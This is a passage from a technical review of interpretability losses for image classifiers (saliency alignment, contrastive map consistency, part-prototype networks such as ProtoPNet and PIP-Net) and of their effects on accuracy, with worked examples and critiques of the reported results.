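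Even with digits, the template is wrong about unusual images. When the stroke falls in the second cell, a map that correctly highlights it has a distance of 0.292 from the template, while a map that highlights the empty middle cell has a distance of 0.012. Templates also leave out informative gaps, such as the empty space on the left of a 3 that distinguishes it from an 8. That space is dark in the average 3, so the loss discourages the map from highlighting it.

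Averaging horses that face left with horses that face right gives a faint head at each end, an example of the blurring that Ignesti and colleagues warn about. Random crops and flips, which are standard in training on photographs, make the animal's position vary even more. Ignesti and colleagues used no augmentation apart from resizing.

Brightness is also an unreliable guide to where the object is in a photograph. Average brightness shows where the object tends to be in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST because the object is brighter than the black background, but in a photograph of a black dog on snow, the brightest pixels are the snow.

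The batch version could avoid the problem of pose only if every batch had many images of each class, so that maps that follow animals around the frame could average out to the template. In a random batch of 64 from a dataset with 200 equally common species, about 85% of the species present have only one image, and for them the batch loss is the same as a per-image loss.

### Agreement between views of one image

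Losses based on transformed copies don't assume a typical pose. If someone mirrors a photograph, the map should be mirrored too. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, write this condition, called equivariance, as

$$M(T(x))\approx T(M(x))$$

where T is a transformation, such as a flip, that leaves the correct class unchanged.

Penalising the difference between the two sides isn't quite enough, because a network could satisfy the condition by always highlighting a blob in the middle of the frame. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, therefore compare each map with the maps of other images as well. Their loss, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency or CGC, is

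$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(T_i(M(x_i)),\,M(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(s(T_i(M(x_i)),\,M(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here s is the cosine similarity of two maps and τ = 0.5. The loss is low when an image's two maps agree and differ from the maps of other images in the batch. With a batch of 32 images, it is 1.65 if each pair matches perfectly and doesn't overlap with any other map, and 3.47 if all the maps are identical. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 3.15 on ImageNet's validation images, close to the value for identical maps, and CGC training lowered this to 2.64.

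CGC and Batch-CAM have opposite effects on the maps of images from the same class. Batch-CAM trains all sevens to have similar maps, at least on average, while CGC pushes the maps of two sevens apart if they are in the same batch.

On ImageNet, CGC lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.76% to 66.37% and ResNet-50's from 76.13% to 74.60%. But it also raised the share of ResNet-50's saliency inside the objects' bounding boxes from 54.77% to 71.75%, although training used no boxes. Pillai and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile, and report that CGC raised accuracy on fine-grained tasks with few labelled images.

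Later results with the same loss are mixed. Jiao and colleagues applied it to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, using a gradient map suited to that architecture. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, accuracy fell from 93.60% to 92.60% for the base-size network and from 92.18% to 90.08% for the large one. On the full ImageNet, two epochs of fine-tuning with CGC raised the base-size network's accuracy from 81.44% to 82.50%. Two epochs of plain fine-tuning raised it to 82.15%, so only 0.35 points of the gain can be due to the loss.

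Jiao and colleagues suspect that CGC makes the maps consistent without making the network's evidence consistent. They tested this by finding the image regions that were enough by themselves to support the prediction, before and after flipping the image. On their overlap scale, the two sets of regions scored 0.14 for the ordinary base-size network and 0.13 after CGC training.

Their own loss acts on these regions directly. It divides the image into 16 regions and adds the most useful one at a time until the network gives its predicted class a score of 0.7. The loss then goes through the mirrored regions of the flipped image in the same order and requires each one to outrank the remaining candidates. Agreement rose to 0.27, while accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 0.28 points. On the full ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.34% to 80.22% for ResNet-50 and from 83.75% to 83.45% for ConvNeXt-B, which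 means 60 and 150 more images were misclassified. Average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by 0.55 and 0.33 points, respectively. The method avoids second derivatives, so it needed 38.9 GB of memory, compared with 64.2 GB for CGC.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between saliency maps and the evidence the model used in brain scans. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of tumour in 3,064 images from 233 patients. With CGC, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of images, up from 27.2%. But when they deleted pixels in order of saliency, the probability of the correct class fell more slowly than for the baseline, which suggests that the highlighted pixels mattered less. One related test showed an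 improvement, and another showed no change.

Mean accuracy in that study rose from 93.63% to 94.87% over five splits of the patients. Akter and colleagues decline to call this an improvement. The standard deviation between splits was 1.6 to 1.9 points, and they used a single random seed.

### Stable predictions under masking

Saliency-guided training, an older method that recent papers still use for comparison, has no target map at all. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted to remove the speckled noise from gradient maps. At each step, the training program finds the pixels with the lowest gradients, usually half of them, and replaces them with random values. It then penalises any change in the predicted probabilities:

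$$L_{\mathrm{interp}}=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{\tilde p_k}$$

This loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities p_k for the original image and p̃_k for the masked one. If masking lowers the probability of "sparrow" from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class problem, the loss is 0.226. Minimizing it trains the network to ignore the masked pixels, which shrinks their gradients further.

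Averaged over five runs, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST and from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On photographs of 260 bird species, it rose from 96.6% to 96.9%, a difference of about four of the 1,350 test images. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the method preserves accuracy. Training with it took 75 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 24 without it.

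Other groups have mostly found larger losses:

- Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, measured a fall from 94.59% to 92.77% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.
- Hong and colleagues found lower accuracy than with ordinary training on seven of eight small datasets, by up to 2.1 points.
- Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran two networks three times on each of five datasets. Accuracy fell in all four comparisons on subsets of ImageNet, by as much as 5.6 points, but rose in four of the six on aerial and satellite images.

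The gains on aerial images are sometimes large. On one of these datasets, saliency-guided training raised VGG16's accuracy from 59.3% to 67.5%, but ordinary dropout, which switches off random features during training, raised it to 68.1%. With ResNet50 on the same dataset, saliency-guided training gained 5.4 points and dropout gained nothing, so not every regulariser would always provide the same benefit.

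Karkehabadi and colleagues reached 95.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, above their baseline, by masking more gently and adding a penalty on correlated features. They masked 25% of the pixels and gave the masking loss a weight of 0.1, where Ismail and colleagues used 1. They didn't test the gentler masking without the penalty, so either change could explain the recovery in accuracy.

Bertoin and colleagues got their best results by doing the reverse, removing the most salient 1% of features during training so that the network had to use others. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 81.0% for VGG16 and from 75.0% to 77.5% for ResNet50. On the full ImageNet, ResNet50 did not improve significantly. The saliency maps became broader, so a loss that concentrates saliency on a few pixels may reduce accuracy when training images are scarce.

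### ALIGN

In ALIGN (November 2025), Hong and colleagues train a second small network, the masker, to produce the target. The masker outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Its main loss compares the probability f_y of the correct class when the classifier sees only the masked region with the probability when it sees only the rest:

$$L_{\mathrm{dist}}=\big(f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))-1\big)^2$$

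The loss is zero when the marked region alone gives a probability of 1 and the rest gives 0. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier, a ResNet-18, is first trained alone for 200 iterations. Training then alternates between the two networks for another 100 iterations, and the classifier's loss moves its Grad-CAM map closer to the mask.

The masker learns from the classifier's outputs, so it will mark the branch if the classifier relies on it. The penalty on large masks may even encourage this when the branch is a more compact clue than the bird.

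Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on the four photograph collections of VLCS, which cover five classes, and on four locations from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife pictures taken by automatic cameras.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | ALIGN (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.35 | 86.91 | +1.56 |
| LabelMe | 80.80 | 80.23 | −0.57 |
| Caltech101 | 99.73 | 99.98 | +0.25 |
| SUN09 | 80.87 | 82.54 | +1.67 |
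| Location 38 | 77.89 | 83.62 | +5.73 |
| Location 43 | 76.35 | 72.47 | −3.88 |
| Location 46 | 72.69 | 77.27 | +4.58 |
| Location 100 | 88.47 | 90.54 | +2.07 |

The average gain is 1.4 points, the best result of any annotation-free loss here that trains maps towards a target, but it is uncertain. Each camera location has about 550 test images on average, so one point at a single location is five or six images, and Hong and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of runs.

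It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from aligning the maps. ALIGN's classifier has another loss term, which blends pairs of images from the same class and penalizes maps that aren't blended to match. To isolate the effect of alignment, Hong and colleagues list results with the alignment term's weight set to zero. Every column is identical to their results for DRE, the earlier method that inspired the blending term. They may have reused the DRE results instead of training ALIGN without alignment.

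ALIGN beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 pairings on VLCS and 6 of 12 on Terra Incognita when networks were trained on one collection or location and tested on another. The changes on Terra Incognita were large in both directions. At location 100, ALIGN raised the accuracy of a network trained at location 38 from 18.8% to 43.0%, but lowered that of a network trained at location 46 from 54.7% to 42.5%.

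## Training with part-prototype losses

Attention-alignment losses can improve a saliency map while the classifier still relies on the background. Part-prototype networks avoid this problem because they classify images using the same similarities that the user sees. But ProtoPNet's new layer, its two interpretability losses, and the step that replaces learned prototypes with real training patches can each change accuracy.

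### From patches to class scores

ProtoPNet keeps the convolutional layers of a pretrained backbone and adds two 1 × 1 convolutional layers, which recombine the features at each location separately. For a bird photograph, the output is a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, one per patch, with values between 0 and 1. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 on CUB-200-2011.

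The network computes the squared distance between a prototype p_j and every patch vector z, turns the distances into similarities and keeps only the largest:

$$g_j=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The constant ε keeps the similarity finite when a patch matches a prototype exactly. With ε = 0.0001, squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of 0.69, 2.40 and 4.61, so close matches count much more than rough ones. The score of class k is the sum of w_kj g_j over all prototypes j. The weight w_kj starts at 1 for the class's own prototypes and at −0.5 for all others.

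In a simple example with two features, the clay-coloured sparrow has one prototype, (0.9, 0.1), and the Brewer's sparrow has one, (0.1, 0.9). The example uses one photograph with three patches.

| Patch | Features | Squared distance to clay-coloured | Squared distance to Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.8, 0.2) | **0.02** | 0.98 |
| Wing | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.41 | **0.25** |
| Branch | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.53 | 0.37 |

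The smallest distances, in bold, give similarities of 3.93 and 1.61. The clay-coloured sparrow's score is 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 3.12, and the Brewer's sparrow's is 1.61 − 0.5 × 3.93 = −0.35. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.970 for the clay-coloured sparrow.

Keeping only the maximum similarity can lower accuracy because it ignores the rest of the image. A bird with ten matching spots gets the same similarity as a bird with one. Carretero and colleagues measured this effect without prototypes or extra losses by replacing average pooling with max pooling in an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.6% on birds and from 87.8% to 75.7% on cars.

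### Three stages of training

Chen and colleagues first train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, with the last layer's weights fixed at 1 and −0.5. The loss is

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{clst}}+\lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{sep}}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{clst}}=\frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{p_j\in P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\mathrm{sep}}=-\frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

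where P_{y_i} is the set of prototypes of image i's correct class. The cluster loss falls when some patch of the image moves closer to some prototype of its own species. The separation loss falls when the nearest prototype of any other species moves further away. In the example, cross-entropy is 0.030, the cluster loss is 0.02 and the separation loss is −0.25. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.08, the total is 0.030 + 0.016 − 0.020 = 0.026.

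Separation is difficult for species that share parts. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, give the example of the chipping sparrow and field sparrow, whose wings look almost the same. A wing prototype for the chipping sparrow has to match the chipping sparrow's wing but not the field sparrow's. The fixed weights of −0.5 also discourage shared matches, because a match with another species' prototype lowers the correct species' score. Training may then drop a part that would help distinguish both sparrows from a third species.

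The second stage is projection. For each prototype, the program searches all training images of its species for the patch with the nearest feature vector, and replaces the prototype with that vector. The prototype now corresponds to a patch of a training photograph, which the network can display. But the rest of the network was trained with the old vector. Suppose projection moves the two prototypes in the example to (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0.8). The smallest squared distances become 0.04 and 0.13, the similarities become 3.26 and 2.16, and the probability of the correct species drops from 0.970 to 0.838. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) cites such abrupt changes as a reason to train without projection.

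The third stage freezes everything except the last layer and fits its weights by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\sum_k\sum_{p_j\notin P_k}\lvert w_{kj}\rvert$$

The penalty moves the weights of −0.5 towards zero, so that the network stops using a bird's lack of resemblance to one species as evidence that it belongs to another. Such evidence can be useful. If both cross-species weights in the projected example go to zero and nothing else changes, the probability falls again, to 0.749. However, the own-class weights can also adjust, and Chen and colleagues report that this stage raises accuracy overall. Huang and colleagues found that, as a side effect, some own-class weights turn negative, so a match with a species' own prototype counts against that species.

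Refitting the last layer can recover much of the accuracy lost by removing prototypes. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed 666 of the 2,000 prototypes from a VGG19 ProtoPNet, using a rule designed to find those that match background. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, then rose to 78.0% when they refitted the last layer.

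### When projection leaves a prediction unchanged

Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move little and the network was confident enough beforehand. Let b be a prototype before projection, a the same prototype afterwards, and z the image patch nearest to b. The theorem assumes that z is also the patch nearest to a, that every class has m′ prototypes, and that the last layer's weights are 1 for a class's own prototypes and 0 for all others. It also needs a number δ between 0 and 1 for which the movements satisfy two limits. For prototypes of the correct class,

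$$\lVert a-b\rVert\le\big(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1\big)\lVert z-b\rVert\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert z-b\rVert\le\sqrt{1-\delta}$$

and for prototypes of every other class,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert\le\theta\,\lVert z-b\rVert-\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad \theta=\min\Big(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1,\ 1-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2-\delta}}\Big)$$

Under these conditions, projection lowers the correct class's score by at most

$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

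and raises any other class's score by at most the same amount. If the top two scores were at least 2Δmax apart, the prediction therefore stays the same.

The guarantee is weak in practice. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) lies between 2 and 2.25 for every allowed δ, so Δmax stays above 0.69 m′ however little the prototypes move. With ten prototypes per class, the top two scores must differ by at least 13.9 for the guarantee to hold. At that gap, the network gives the top species about a million times the probability of the runner-up, a ratio that is hard to reach when the two are similar sparrows.

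The limits on movement are also tightest for the best matches, because they are proportional to the distance between prototype and patch. In the example, the clay-coloured sparrow's prototype was 0.141 from the head patch, so the theorem would have allowed it to move at most 0.058. It moved 0.141 and the prediction still didn't change, which is possible because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The conditions also require cross-species weights of 0, but in the training schedule these weights are −0.5 at the first projection. Measuring accuracy just before and just after projection is a better check than the theorem.

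### ProtoPNet's accuracy by backbone

The second and third columns below give Chen and colleagues' results on CUB-200-2011, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. They trained the baseline and ProtoPNet on the same augmented images, cropped to the birds' bounding boxes. The last two columns give the changes in a second set of figures, which Wang and colleagues list for cropped images of birds and cars.

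| Backbone | Baseline (%) | ProtoPNet (%) | Change (points) | Second set, birds | Second set, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6 ± 0.2 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | +1.5 | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| VGG19 | 75.1 ± 0.4 | 78.0 ± 0.2 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | 79.2 ± 0.1 | −3.1 | −3.6 | −3.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 78.0 ± 0.3 | −3.5 | −1.6 | −4.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 ± 0.1 | 80.2 ± 0.2 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −4.3 |
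| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 ± 0.2 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | −2.1 | −1.3 | −3.0 |

Chen and colleagues call ProtoPNet's accuracy comparable to the baseline's. The largest drop in accuracy, 3.5 points, means about 200 more misidentified birds. For every network except DenseNet-121, the change is several times the spread between runs and has the same sign in all three comparisons. ProtoPNet therefore seems to improve accuracy for VGG networks and reduce it for the others.

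VGG may gain accuracy because the prototype layer replaces its usual head, whose large fully connected layers have more than 100 million parameters and can easily overfit about 30 images per species. ResNets and DenseNets just average the feature maps and take a weighted sum, so replacing their heads brings no similar benefit. If this is right, a VGG network with an averaging head should gain as much as ProtoPNet did, and the prototypes would not be the cause of the gain. Neither set of figures includes that control.

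The prototype layer may also act as a bottleneck that keeps the better backbones from using all they have learned. Baseline accuracy ranges from 74.6% to 82.3% across backbones, but ProtoPNet's ranges only from 76.1% to 80.2%. Wang and colleagues' results on uncropped bird images support this. Using 40 prototypes per species instead of 10 raised accuracy on all seven backbones, by 1.6 to 3.7 points. Even with 40, ProtoPNet remained below the baseline on four of them.

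Chen and colleagues also added up the class scores of three ProtoPNets, built on VGG19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. The combination reached 84.8% on cropped birds, more than any single network in the table. On uncropped photographs, three networks with accuracies of 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% reached 80.8% together. The combined network's explanations still list similar patches, but three times as many. Adding up the scores of three ordinary networks usually raises accuracy too, so the result doesn't show that prototypes can be used without losing accuracy. A fair test would compare three combined ProtoPNets with three combined baselines, but Chen and colleagues compare theirs with single models.

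### What later networks changed

The cluster loss needs only one of a species' ten prototypes to match, so nothing stops several of them from converging on the same part. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, still list repetitive prototypes as a main weakness of this family. TesNet, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (a different Wang and Liu), makes the prototypes of each class perpendicular to one another. The usual penalty is

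$$L_{\mathrm{orth}}=\sum_c\big\lVert P_c^{\top}P_c-I\big\rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of P_c are the prototypes of class c, scaled to unit length, and the norm adds up the squares of all entries. Two prototypes with a cosine similarity of 0.8 contribute 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, and perpendicular ones contribute nothing.

Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that TesNet was more accurate than the ordinary network on cropped birds with all six backbones, by 0.6 to 8.0 points. On cars, the difference ranged from −1.7 to +3.0 points. The gains can't be attributed to the orthogonality loss alone, because TesNet also measures similarity differently. A revised ProtoPNet by Huang and colleagues was 2.6 to 5.8 points more accurate than the original on five backbones, but besides adding an orthogonality loss, they changed the similarity function, removed one of the two added layers, shortened the prototypes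 and slowed the decay of the learning rate.

ST-ProtoPNet, the network of Wang and colleagues (2023), has two sets of prototypes with opposite losses. For each pair of classes, a closeness loss raises the similarity of their least similar prototypes, and a discrimination loss lowers the similarity of their most similar ones:

$$L_{\mathrm{close}}=-\sum_{c<c'}\ \min_{p\in P_c,\,q\in P_{c'}}p^{\top}q,\qquad L_{\mathrm{disc}}=\sum_{c<c'}\ \max_{p\in P_c,\,q\in P_{c'}}p^{\top}q$$

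The closeness loss is based on an idea from support vector machines, older classifiers whose decisions depend on the training examples nearest the boundary between classes. Prototypes near the boundary have to capture fine differences between similar parts, such as the heads of two albatross species, while prototypes far from it can match more obvious features. For example, some of the albatross prototypes that Wang and colleagues trained with the discrimination loss matched the sea. The final network adds the class scores from both sets of prototypes.

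PIP-Net, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, does without distances and projection. Each feature map is itself a prototype, and a softmax at every location forces the maps to compete for the patch. Two losses shape the maps:

$$L_{A}=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{hw}\cdot z''_{hw}\big),\qquad L_{T}=-\frac1D\sum_{d}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_b p_{b,d}\Big)+\varepsilon\Big)$$

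The vectors z′ and z″ describe the same patch in two differently altered copies of a photograph. The alignment loss L_A is zero only if the network assigns the patch entirely to the same prototype in both copies. If it splits the patch evenly between the same two prototypes in both, the loss is 0.693, so L_A favors assigning each patch to one prototype as well as matching the assignments across copies. The network could still minimize L_A by assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype. The tanh loss L_T prevents this by requiring each of the D prototypes to appear somewhere in the batch. Here p_{b,d} is the highest value of prototype d in image b. A prototype whose values add up to 0.01 over the batch contributes 4.6 to the loss before averaging, and one whose values add up to 2 contributes 0.04.

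Nauta and colleagues train with these two losses alone for 10 epochs and then add the classification loss for 60 more. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on birds, almost the same as the 84.2% that Carretero and colleagues later measured for the ordinary network. It used about 495 prototypes in total and an average of four for the predicted species.

OPAL (August 2026), which Carretero and colleagues train with cross-entropy alone, fixes in advance what the other networks encourage with penalties. Each class owns five coordinates of the output vector, and its score is minus the distance between that vector and a target with equal values in those five coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Both vectors have length 1. If all the evidence falls on one of the five coordinates, the cosine similarity to the target is 1/√5 = 0.447, and if it is spread evenly, the similarity is 1. Plain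 cross-entropy therefore rewards the use of five different prototypes, and there is no loss weight to tune. (The scores can't differ by more than √2, so by the published formula even a perfect match among 200 species gets a probability of only 2%. These probabilities are useless as measures of confidence.)

OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons across nine backbones and five datasets, and its average gain over all 45 was 2.9 points. On ImageNet it lost 0.6 points. Weak baselines probably inflate the average gain. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 72.6% on cropped birds, nearly ten points less than the smaller ResNet-34 of Chen and colleagues. OPAL raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 80.8%, still below that of the ResNet-34.

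### Switching one loss on or off

Each comparison in the table changes only one loss and keeps the prototype layer the same. The comparisons for the closeness and discrimination losses come from Wang and colleagues (2023). The feature-alignment loss is by Huang and colleagues, who average their results over four runs. This loss compares how similar locations are to one another in the deep feature maps and in an early layer, and penalises the deep maps when the two patterns differ. In the early layer, each location still depends on a small part of the image.

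| Loss | Backbone and images | Without (%) | With (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | VGG19, cropped birds | 78.2 | 78.6 | +0.4 |
| Closeness | VGG19, cropped birds | 78.2 | 79.7 | +1.5 |
| Discrimination | ResNet-50, full birds | 86.5 | 87.2 | +0.7 |
| Closeness | ResNet-50, full birds | 86.5 | 87.5 | +1.0 |
| Discrimination | ResNet-34, dogs | 80.9 | 82.6 | +1.7 |
| Closeness | ResNet-34, dogs | 80.9 | 83.0 | +2.1 |
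| Feature alignment | VGG19, birds | 82.1 | 82.5 | +0.4 |
| Feature alignment | ResNet-34, birds | 83.6 | 84.0 | +0.4 |
| Feature alignment | ResNet-152, birds | 84.3 | 85.1 | +0.8 |
| Feature alignment | DenseNet-121, birds | 84.8 | 85.4 | +0.6 |
| Feature alignment | DenseNet-161, birds | 85.8 | 86.5 | +0.7 |

All eleven changes are positive, so adding a loss to a prototype network doesn't have to lower its accuracy. But researchers are unlikely to publish a new loss that makes their network worse, and the smallest gains are not much larger than the spread between runs. The comparisons also keep ProtoPNet's own cluster and separation losses on throughout, so they don't show the effect of those two losses.

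The closeness and discrimination losses both help, which is odd because the first pulls the prototypes of different classes together and the second pushes them apart. The argument from support vector machines explains only why the closeness loss helps. Perhaps almost any constraint on where the prototypes lie reduces overfitting when there are 30 images per species, but testing that would require a control loss with no particular rationale.

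In ST-ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, setting the weight of both losses to zero lowered accuracy on cropped birds from 83.5% to 81.6%. The ordinary ResNet-34 scored 82.2%, so the prototype network beat this baseline with the two losses but not without them. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gain came merely from adding two sets of scores. Averaged over six backbones, accuracy was 83.3% with one set of prototypes trained with the closeness loss, 83.6% with two such sets, and 84.2% with one set of each kind. Most of the gain over a single set therefore came from combining different kinds of prototypes.

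For PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues report how the prototypes change when training adds the classification loss, but their main results don't include accuracy without the alignment or tanh loss. Carretero and colleagues removed two parts of OPAL's architecture rather than a loss. Without max pooling and the competition between feature maps, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but the share of prototypes that stayed on one part of the bird fell from 50.5% to 40.3%. A design choice can affect the explanations much more than the accuracy.

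### Similar to the network, but not to people

All these networks are built on the assumption that patches with similar feature vectors also look similar to a person. Nauta and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog in the picture. A network trained on the labels can learn a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs, because both predict the same class. The network would classify the scenes correctly, but its explanation might wrongly imply that a dog looks like a sun. The cluster loss encourages this, since it moves patches from the same class towards a shared prototype regardless of what they show.

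Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens with birds. For every test image of a prototype's species, they drew a 72 × 72 pixel box around the prototype's best match and noted which of 15 annotated body parts it contained. They called a prototype consistent if the same part was in the box in at least 80% of the images. Only 15% to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the backbone, even though the box covers a tenth of the picture and often contains several parts. When they added random noise to the images, the set of parts in the box stayed the same only 54% to 60% of the time.

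People have similar trouble with prototypes. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) concluded that the prototypes of a ProtoPNet with 75.9% accuracy on birds were hard to recognise as anything in particular when seen by themselves. PIP-Net reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) used an automatic rule to pick the ten most suspect prototypes of a PIP-Net trained on birds and showed them to 18 people, who judged 91.7% of them inconsistent. Because of how the prototypes were picked, this figure doesn't represent typical ones.

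On birds, making prototypes more consistent seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all. Nauta and colleagues took the ten best-matching patches for each prototype and computed the share that contained the same body part. The share was 46% for ProtoPNet and 65% for PIP-Net, both with ResNet backbones, and 93% for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny. The ConvNeXt figure was 60% before PIP-Net's training added the classification loss, so learning to classify made the prototypes more consistent. Huang and colleagues raised the share of consistent prototypes to between 57% and 72%, and their networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all five backbones. However, their baseline figures are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, so the ordinary networks weren't trained with the newer settings.

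Huang and colleagues argue that consistency and accuracy rise together. This held among the networks they compared, and ProtoPNet was more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes. LucidPPN, a later network that gets its parts from a separate part-finding network, is an exception. In the comparison by Carretero and colleagues, it has the highest consistency, at 71.2%, but its accuracy of 81.5% is 2.7 points below the baseline.

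The drop in accuracy is larger on more varied pictures. On PartImageNet, which covers 158 ImageNet classes, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy and an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%. Nauta and colleagues hadn't tuned PIP-Net for this dataset, so part of the gap may be avoidable. Carretero and colleagues found PIP-Net 4.5 points below the baseline on dog breeds and 3.8 points below it on flowers, but 1.0 point above it on a smaller set of cat and dog breeds.

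Michalski and colleagues tried repairing a trained PIP-Net instead of training it differently. They duplicated each of the ten suspect prototypes and fine-tuned the two copies on different groups of patches, such as heads and wings. For these prototypes, the share of patches showing the same body part rose from 84% to 90%, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But ten is only about 2% of the prototypes in such a network. On synthetic birds, accuracy fell as they split more prototypes.

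## Setting the weight of the interpretability loss

Attention-alignment and prototype losses have raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others, partly because of the loss weight λ. With a tiny λ the network is almost the same as the baseline, and with a huge one it may barely learn the classes. Between these extremes, accuracy depends on which classifiers the loss rules out, how many training images there are, and whether training finds a good classifier among those that remain.

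### Ruling out good classifiers and bad ones

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on learning. H is the set of all classifiers that training could produce, and H_I is the subset that counts as interpretable. The paper leaves interpretability undefined and needs only a yes-or-no judgement on each classifier, such as whether a group of people would find its highlighted regions sensible. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, either from H or from H_I.

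Write R(h) for the probability that classifier h gets a new image wrong, and ĥ for the learner's pick from H. Its error rate has two parts:

$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in H}R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in H}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the set. The estimation error is the additional error from picking a worse classifier because it fits the training images by chance.

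Restricting the choice to H_I can raise the approximation error but can't lower it, because every classifier in H_I is also in H. For example, if the best bird classifier uses both plumage and habitat, a rule against using habitat excludes it. But a smaller set contains fewer classifiers that fit the training data by chance, so the estimation error may fall.

For example, suppose the best classifier in H has an error rate of 10% and the best in H_I has 12%. With few training images, the estimation errors might be 8 points for H and 4 points for H_I. The totals are then 18% and 16%, so the restriction raises accuracy by 2 points. With many images, the estimation errors might shrink to 1 point and 0.5 points. The totals become 11% and 12.5%, and the same restriction lowers accuracy by 1.5 points.

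Dziugaite and colleagues support this with a standard bound for two-class problems. The estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error anywhere in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, that gap is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. H_I never has a larger VC dimension than H. If m is far larger than d for the full set, there is little estimation error to remove, and the restriction can only lower accuracy or leave it about the same. This would fit the ClickMe results, where the gain shrank on the full ImageNet training set. The bound gives no usable number for most deep networks, though, because their VC dimension is usually much larger than the number of images.

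A restriction can also make a good classifier harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of short logical rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. No efficient algorithm can learn such rules in that form, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it is allowed to write each rule as a much longer list of conditions, which is harder to read. Similarly, gradient descent may never reach an accurate network with good saliency maps, even if one exists.

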